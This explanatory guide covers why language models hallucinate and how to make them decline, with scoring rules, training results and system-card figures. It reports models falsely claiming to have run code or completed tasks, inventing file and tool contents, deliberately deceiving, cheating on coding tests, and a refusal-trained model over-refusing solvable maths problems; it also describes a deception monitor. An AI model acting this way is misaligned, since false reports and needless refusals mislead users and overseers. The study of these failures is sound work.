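A model should decline more readily when a wrong answer would do more harm. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

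p − (1 − p) × L

An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, where L is the number of points lost for a wrong answer. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the model should decline to give an answer that is 60% likely to be right, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. With L = 1, the threshold is 50% and the same answer is worth giving, with an expected score of 0.2. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so their threshold is zero. The obscure botanist's most likely birth year had a probability of 1/2, so it is worth giving only if a wrong year loses less than one point.

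A test can also reward declining instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and declining L/(1 + L), the model should answer in the same cases as when a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version for instructions because it is easier to understand. If declining earns 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

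The rule helps only if the model has a usable estimate of p, but the model doesn't have to be large to have one. In a blog post about their work, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it states how the answer will be scored. To see what difference this makes, they gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models from 2025, with and without a simple fix for guessing:

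1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

The table shows results for questions that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right, without the fix | Right, with it | Wrong, without the fix | Wrong, with it |
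|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The fix removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who compares versions by accuracy would reject it. Grok 4's right answers fell by 13 percentage points and its wrong answers by 32. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the fix raises Grok 4's score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 13/32 of a point, or about 0.4. This break-even penalty is highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at a little over half a point.

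The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the rule stated, the fix improved every model's score at every threshold. At a threshold of 0, a model has no reason to decline because there is no penalty, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The improvement at that threshold therefore shows that stating the rule lets a developer adapt the fix to it, not that declining can raise accuracy.

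Stating the penalty also helped without the fix. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they still didn't decline nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the fix scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions had set that as the threshold for each answer.

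Kalai and colleagues used default settings, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the four models. They also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A developer can state one in the system's standing instructions, but these results suggest that the model will still answer too often when errors are heavily penalized.

### Prompts that allow the model to decline

Many developers just add a line to the prompt such as "say if you are unsure", which sometimes fails completely. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for one author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

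More detailed instructions work better. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. A standing instruction describing such situations made models decline more of these questions, with no significant rise in mistaken refusals. The researchers recommend the instruction as a practical measure but doubt that it makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

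A prompt can also make a model too cautious. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes an instruction for models that answer questions about images and documents. It tells the model to work out what evidence is present and what is missing before deciding whether to answer. On one test set, the best result was 64.3% on answerable questions and 62.8% on unanswerable ones. On a document test set, the same instruction reached 82.8% on unanswerable questions but only 46.4% on answerable ones. Anyone who tries such a prompt should test it on both kinds of question.

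### Training with refusal examples or a score for declining

The most direct way to teach a model to decline is to show it examples. In a method called R-Tuning, the developer finds questions that the model can't answer and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model as usual.

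The labels are specific to one model, so a developer has to make new ones for every model. They also describe what the model knew before training and don't change as it learns. Wei and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, with a reward that has three values:

- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for declining
- −1 for a wrong answer

The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, and a group of eight contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average reward is (2 − 5)/8, or about −0.4, so declining is above average and becomes more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is positive and declining becomes less likely. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers therefore trains the model to decline when fewer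 than half of its attempted answers are right.

A reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else can't teach a model to decline when it does not know. If every answer in a group is either wrong or "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so the model doesn't learn to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the CRAG collection and tested it on CRAG and three others. The table gives averages over all four when the model answered without search results. The last column is calculated from the other two.

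| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with refusal examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-value reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-value reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Refusal examples reduced wrong answers, but they also reduced right answers by more than a third. The three-value reward reduced wrong answers further and kept nearly as many right answers as prompting did. Its accuracy was nearly six points lower than that of the two-value reward.

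Training on refusal examples hurt performance much more on a task outside the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained on refusal examples declined 91.3% of the problems and got only 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-value reward got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%. A model that learns to decline obscure factual questions may start refusing tasks it could do easily, so a developer should include such tasks in any test.

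The reward for declining sets how cautious the model becomes. If the reward is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for declining, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG, this time with search results. In the table, the threshold and the last column are calculated from this formula and their results.

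| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Right minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for declining works best. But they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that this reward trains for. If a wrong answer loses three points, the most cautious version scores highest, as the threshold rule predicts. No single reward is best for every use, and a developer of a medical assistant should probably choose a higher one than a developer of a quiz game.

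### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of fixing one threshold during training, a developer can teach the model to state how likely its answer is to be right and let each application decide what to do with that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model thinks, answers and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

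reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge probabilities.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. Its value is then p². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average score of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives only 0.2. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

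With a logarithmic penalty, another way of scoring confidence, a model could score better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 at best, while an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack information needed to answer. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the last two columns are averages over six other test sets.

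| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a separate experiment on maths problems, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. In one variant, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 sample analyses of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration after maths training, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

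A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it is right 62% of the time and says it is 62% confident in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. It would have a Brier score of about 0.24, where lower is better, and RLCR scored 0.21 on HotpotQA. Much of RLCR's improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall. Some of it was more useful. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time, up from 50% (chance) after training for correctness alone.

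A system that uses RLCR still needs a rule for when to refuse, such as withholding answers with confidence below 75%. This should work fairly well on questions like those in training. On other subjects, where stated confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average, a developer would need to check what share of answers above the threshold are right. Withholding an answer may also be safer than showing it with its confidence level, since Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard low-confidence warnings.

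Newer methods build on the same reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends it to training over several possible answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

### How reasoning training can make models decline less

Thinking before answering can help a model recognize that a question can't be answered. But developers usually train it to think by rewarding correct final answers, and this can make it stop declining such questions.

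Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, including in maths and science. When they let one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer, it got more answerable problems right but declined no more of the unanswerable ones, and on one test it declined fewer. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

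Tülu 3's developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so abstention can be compared across stages. The early stages mostly improved abstention, though they made it worse for questions with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, reduced abstention.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found an even larger effect. Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small models on competition maths problems with a reward for correct answers. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, the models were tested on three sets of unanswerable questions and declined between 0% and 16% of them, in most cases no more than 2%.

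To fix this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, usually made by deleting a necessary detail or making it vague. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 2% to 9% after the standard training. Its accuracy stayed at 72% on one maths test, but fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline unanswerable maths problems.

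These results probably make the repair look better than it is. All the answerable test questions were maths problems, so the results can't show whether a model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions also declines factual questions it could answer. About 13% of the modified problems that the researchers checked by hand were faulty, so training would sometimes have rewarded a refusal when the problem was still solvable. On answerable problems, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so training teaches the model to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given, but does little to make it decline solvable problems that are too hard for it.

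Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to decline if so. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. The reasoning models also declined less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison study, though the people had an easier task because the form asked them directly whether each question was answerable.

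The effect isn't limited to small models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models decline robot instructions that are impossible or ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning levels, perhaps because longer thinking gave it more chances to construct a plausible workaround. Overall, the six models in the study declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when it was unclear which object the user meant.

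A model's thinking often includes doubts that its final answer omits. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning that expressed uncertainty but ended in a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not tell the user. This resembles the finding that some models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names but answer anyway. Someone who can read a model's thinking should therefore check it for doubts or invented assumptions that are missing from the answer.

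Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models could detect that necessary information was missing within about the first quarter of their thinking. They then trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using a reward called SURE. It combines a score for the final reply with a penalty for continuing to think after the model has established whether necessary information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the thinking became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions.

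Reasoning training doesn't have to make a model guess. RLCR also trains a model to think before it answers, and GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, declined most SimpleQA questions. The reward used in training seems to matter more than whether the model thinks first. A developer who switches to a reasoning model, or raises its thinking budget, should still rerun tests of unanswerable questions, because better accuracy on ordinary questions can hide a drop in how often the model declines.

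## Made-up accounts of files, images and actions

Models can make up inputs and events as well as facts about the world. If a user attaches a contract and asks for a summary but the upload fails, the model may summarise a contract it never received. A model may also report that a program passed its tests when it never ran them. The re-elicitation test doesn't help here, because rephrasing the question can't bring out the contents of a file that didn't arrive.

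### How a missing input turns into an answer

A chat program converts an attachment into tokens and places them in the model's input next to the user's request. This step can fail when a scanned PDF contains pictures of pages but no text, the program cuts off a long file, or a link leads to a login page. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to the AI model Claude, reports that in many of these cases the program passes on an empty or damaged input without an error message. If a lease is missing, for example, the model still has the user's request, perhaps a file name, and what it learned about leases in training, which is enough to predict a typical summary with a deposit and a notice period.

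Invented tool results arise in a similar way. To search the web or run code, a model writes a request in a set format. The surrounding software runs the request, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. Because the result is text, the model can also write one itself. Earlier Claude models often wrote both the request and an invented reply, as if a database had responded, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. This online article summarizes the system card (Anthropic's report on abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model.

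Agents, which are models that work through several steps with tools, can also save made-up content in files that remain after the conversation ends. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) presents 200 simple tasks for agents, each with an obstacle such as a broken tool or an incomplete instruction. In one example, a download fails, and the agent makes up the file's contents, saves them and reports success, so checking only that the file exists would not reveal the fabrication.

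### Tests with missing images and broken tools

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers tested models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. They also gave models browsing tasks with broken tools and coding tasks with obstacles. The table shows how often the researchers classified a response as deceptive, meaning that it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

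| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about removed images | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and invented past experiences. The research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025 and found it claiming to have run code when it had no tool for doing so.

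Some of the improvement in GPT-5 did not last. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card compares the thinking versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed images, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Removed images, looser answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing when every tool call returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Sample of ordinary ChatGPT use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

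OpenAI attributes part of the rise in made-up answers about removed images to prompts such as "Only output an integer", since a model can't obey that instruction and also report a missing image. This may explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse with the strict format. But GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 with the looser format, and the format made no difference to GPT-5.1. A developer who needs a bare number should allow a value such as "null" for a missing input, then check that the model uses it.

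Some of the coding tasks didn't match the code that came with them, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model attempted the work instead of falsely claiming success.

The deception rate in ordinary use fell by about four fifths, but the results for missing images got much worse. Someone building a system to read invoices therefore can't rely on a developer's overall deception rate and should test how the system responds when an invoice is missing.

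Results from 2026 are also mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model asked for missing context in health conversations much less often than GPT-5.2 did. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. This was only one task, and Apollo saw no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour.

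Anthropic's models improved on the company's own tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 93.8% of cases where a prompt lacked its attachment or still contained an unfilled placeholder. When a prompt called for a capability the model didn't have, it did so in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two companies use different tests, so these figures don't establish whose models are more reliable.

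### Questions that assume something false

A question can presuppose an event that never happened. If asked "Why did Thomas Tompion leave Edinburgh for London?", a model may reply that Edinburgh had too few wealthy customers, although Tompion came from Bedfordshire. The most direct way to continue from such a question is to give a reason for the false event. Gao and colleagues studied the same behaviour in their over-compliance experiments, in which models accepted that cats have feathers.

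Models seem to have improved less on false premises than on missing inputs. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on AbstentionBench, only part of which concerns false premises. GPT-5 recognised 53% of the questions it should have declined to answer, compared with 44% for o3. On Anthropic's false-premise test, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0% for honesty and Opus 4.6 scored 76.0%.

One likely reason is that a model can detect a missing image from its input alone, but to detect a false premise it has to know the relevant fact and recall it while answering a question about something else. A user can check for a false premise by asking about it separately in a new conversation, as with the travel guide. A system could do this automatically by listing a question's assumptions and checking each one before answering. This is a reasonable design, but none of these results test it.

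### Made-up explanations of the model's own reasoning

Users often ask a model how it reached an answer, and it may make up that account too. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

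The model calculates the sum in its activations, and only the token it chooses becomes part of the text. It can use some of those activations when predicting later tokens, but pretraining doesn't teach it to describe them accurately. Pretraining does provide many examples of people explaining how to carry the 1. When the model explains the sum, it is therefore predicting new text, and the explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right.

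When users can read a model's thinking, they have more evidence of how it reached its answer, because the model produced the thinking first and may have used it. But the thinking can also leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic warns in a post on reasoning models that nobody can be certain a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer. For example, in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 received health questions that included a patient's self-diagnosis. In its thinking, the model treated the self-diagnosis warily and didn't visibly cite it as evidence, yet it was more likely to choose that diagnosis as its final answer.

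Asking a model "Did you really read the file?" or "Why did you write that?" is a poor way to investigate a suspicious reply, because a confession may be as inaccurate as the original claim.

### What might cause these inventions

Researchers have proposed at least three causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported explanation is that training rewards work that looks complete. If a grader can't tell whether the model ran the tests, a false report of success may receive as much reward as a true one. OpenAI suggests that models can learn to trick fallible graders in this way. The large improvement from o3 to GPT-5, which OpenAI rewarded for admitting failure, fits this explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

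In some cases, the model's thinking suggests that it is being deliberately deceptive. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to run a piece of code exactly as written and give the result, a request they chose as beyond its abilities. They report that the model's thinking often reveals intentional deception on difficult requests of this kind. They suggest that the cause might be deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its rules before answering, but they also offer other explanations. Their examples are evidence that some false claims of this kind are deliberate, but they don't show that all are. OpenAI's missing-image test for GPT-5.2 measured only whether the model attempted an answer, not whether it intended to deceive.

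Another possible cause is imitation. Training text contains many posts by people who really did run the code or spend an afternoon reading a report, so "I tested this on my laptop" is a natural continuation. This could explain claims with no obvious benefit for the model, such as saying that a two-minute task took all afternoon, which is of no use to the user. This is still conjecture, but comparing how often the same model makes such claims before and after post-training would help to test it.

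The third proposed explanation is that the model can no longer access its earlier thinking. Some systems remove a model's thinking from the conversation after each reply. If the user then asks how the model found a number, its input contains the number but not the steps, so it has to guess them. Transluce raised this as a possible cause of o3's behaviour. It is easy to test by keeping the thinking in the input and asking the same follow-up question. But it can't explain why a model describes a missing image in its first reply, because the system hasn't removed any thinking yet.

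### What reduces them

The safest remedy is to catch the failure before the model can respond to it. If a file converter finds no text, the software can show the user an error and send nothing to the model. If only part of a file was read, the software can tell both the user and the model how much, such as "read 12 of 60 pages". Hetzscholdt's essay proposes reports of this kind. They don't depend on how the model behaves, but they cover only failures the software can detect.

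Tools should also report failures explicitly, since a model can't pass on an error it has no sign of. But an error message may not be enough. In a test where every browsing call returned an error, GPT-5.2's replies were still deceptive 9.1% of the time. The test didn't compare this with silent failures, so it can't show how much the messages helped.

A simple check for text files is to have the model copy a sentence from the file, then have a program search for that sentence in the original. The search is necessary because the model could invent the quotation. A match shows that the model received some of the text, and it's better to ask for a sentence near the end in case the file was cut short. A match doesn't show that the passage supports the model's answer. The essay also recommends quotations, but the logic of the check is stronger than the experimental evidence for it.

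For actions, the equivalent is a log kept by the software, not the model, because the model's own list of completed steps could also be made up. If a model reports that 14 tests passed and the log shows no test run, the report is false. For a download, the log should show that the transfer succeeded, because the presence of the file isn't enough when the model may have written it. Better still, the software can insert the test results into the report directly, so that the model doesn't write them.

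OpenAI also uses a monitor that checks a model's thinking for signs of deception. On an internal test dataset, it caught 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. Deception may be rarer in real use than in the test data, so a larger share of the flags there could be false alarms. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's in a sample representative of ordinary use.

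Prompts can help a little. In November 2025, Anthropic compared techniques for making models more honest and found that the best were prompts that encourage honesty, and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. *Section 4a* of the online summary of the Mythos Preview card reports that, on impossible coding problems, a prompt against cheating reduced the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview cheated from 37.5% to 20.0%. For Opus 4.6, the share fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. These coding results are only indirect evidence that telling a model to report missing files and failed tools will work, because they measure cheating rather than false reports.

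The largest measured improvement followed training in which OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't do a task. OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, removed important content from requests, and set coding tasks that the model could not complete. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. The training situations closely resembled the tests, though, so the results may overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar failures.

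Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy, and the GPT-5.2 results show that a later version may do worse. Anyone who relies on a model to read files or run tools should keep a few broken test cases, such as an empty PDF, a deleted image and a tool that always fails, and rerun them whenever the model or the answer format changes.

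## Facts the model has stored but does not recall

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. For example, it may give Thomas Tompion's birthplace for only two of ten paraphrases of the same question. Recall also tends to fail when a fact is rare, when the answer depends on an intermediate fact, and when the question reverses the order in which the model learned the fact. These failures are partly due to how a model looks facts up.

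### How a model looks up a fact

Each layer of a transformer combines attention with a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how the two work together when a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the activations at the last token of its name. These activations come to represent many things about Beats Music, not just its owner.
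2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to pick out the matching attribute and copy it to the last token, where the model predicts "Apple".

The researchers tested this account by blocking attention. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token first. They also converted the activations at the subject's name into a list of the highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", the list from GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

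The study covered only two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and only questions they answered correctly. Attention heads extracted the answer in this way in about 70% of cases. Other models may store facts elsewhere. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that models based on Qwen store facts more in attention than in MLPs.

### Lookups that fail early or late

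In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the same account to study wrong answers. They gave three models about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is". For each error, they ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the MLPs favoured them at the subject's name. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% in any layer, they classed the lookup as failing early. If it did, they concluded that attention had failed to select it later.

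| Model | Right answers | Errors from early failures | Errors from late failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

In late failures, the subject was usually more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital would fit this pattern. To check the causes, the researchers added random noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer, then swapped individual outputs between that run and the original. Early MLP outputs mattered most in early failures, and upper-layer attention outputs mattered most in late ones.

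Late failures look like recall failures, while an early failure could mean that the fact is missing or that the lookup didn't reach it. But the top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and the right answer could be among them just because it is related to the subject, so the table may overstate how often the model had the fact. Uncertainty doesn't clearly separate the two types. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain in early failures, but their figures show slightly more uncertainty in late ones.

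They also fine-tuned each model on questions it had got wrong, with an added objective that strengthened the right answer in the MLP outputs and favoured it over the wrong one in attention. On paraphrases of the training questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, Llama 2 got 47.6% right, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept more of its earlier right answers. But the test reused facts that the training had supplied, so the results show that the method can repair known errors, not that it improves recall of other facts.

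### Questions that need two facts

A model may know two facts and still fail to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In the early layers, the activations at "Imagine" come to represent John Lennon. This information then moves to the last token, where later layers produce "Yoko Ono".

The researchers built 82,020 such questions and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They dropped a question if the model could answer it by association, for example if "The spouse of Imagine is" produced "Yoko Ono". They then studied cases where a model answered both parts correctly but got the combined question wrong.

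To see when the model had worked out the first part of a two-step question, researchers copied activations into another prompt that led the model to describe what they represented. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name first appeared around layer 9 when the final answer was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong. The later the name appears, the fewer layers remain for the second lookup, and those layers may not hold the fact it needs. This can't explain every failure, because in two of the six models the intermediate name appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

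Biran and colleagues then reran the failed questions, copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one so the model could use the layers in between again. At least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and a question counted as a success if any one of them worked, so some successes may be luck. Nobody knows in advance which pair will work, and the researchers don't consider the method practical yet. They expect step-by-step prompting to be far more effective.

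If the model writes "John Lennon" in its thinking, the name becomes part of the input, and the second lookup can start from the first layer. Without thinking, the model has to complete both lookups in one pass.

Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a similar two-step path in the Dallas example. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate fact, but it doesn't show how often models fail to answer such questions correctly.

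A user can test for this problem by asking about each part of the question in a new conversation. For example, if a model names Linda McCartney as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the user can ask "Who performed 'Imagine'?" and then "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" If the model answers "Paul McCartney" to the first question, that is the error to investigate. If it answers both correctly, it has the facts but failed to combine them, and asking it to name the performer first should help.

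### The reversal curse

A model can learn that A is B without being able to answer a question that starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) with invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts written with the name first and 30 with the description first, each paraphrased 30 ways. They then tested each fact in both directions, giving the model either the name or the description and asking for the other.

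| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Training a model on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but does little or nothing to raise the probability of A after B, which the model computes from a different input. In tests, a model that had learned facts with the name before the description gave the correct name no higher probability after the description than a random name. A model can reverse a fact that appears in its input, so the problem isn't an inability to reason.

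The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it gave the celebrity's name only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. This evidence is less direct because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have avoided some questions for privacy reasons, but Llama models without post-training showed the same gap.

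The training objective also affects recall. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learned partly by filling in blanks. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

### How often stored facts stay out of reach

Tests with invented facts show that reversal can fail, but they don't measure how often recall fails in ordinary models. To measure that, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models, with and without thinking, and sampled eight answers to every question.

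One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions fall into three groups:

- Two questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. One gives the opening of the Wikipedia article, stops just before "Bobby Paterson" and asks the model to continue. The other gives similar context and asks for the bassist's name.
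- Four questions test whether the model knows the fact without that context. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a natural wording.
- The other four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and as known if the model passes all four questions in the second group. Combining these results gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

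| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
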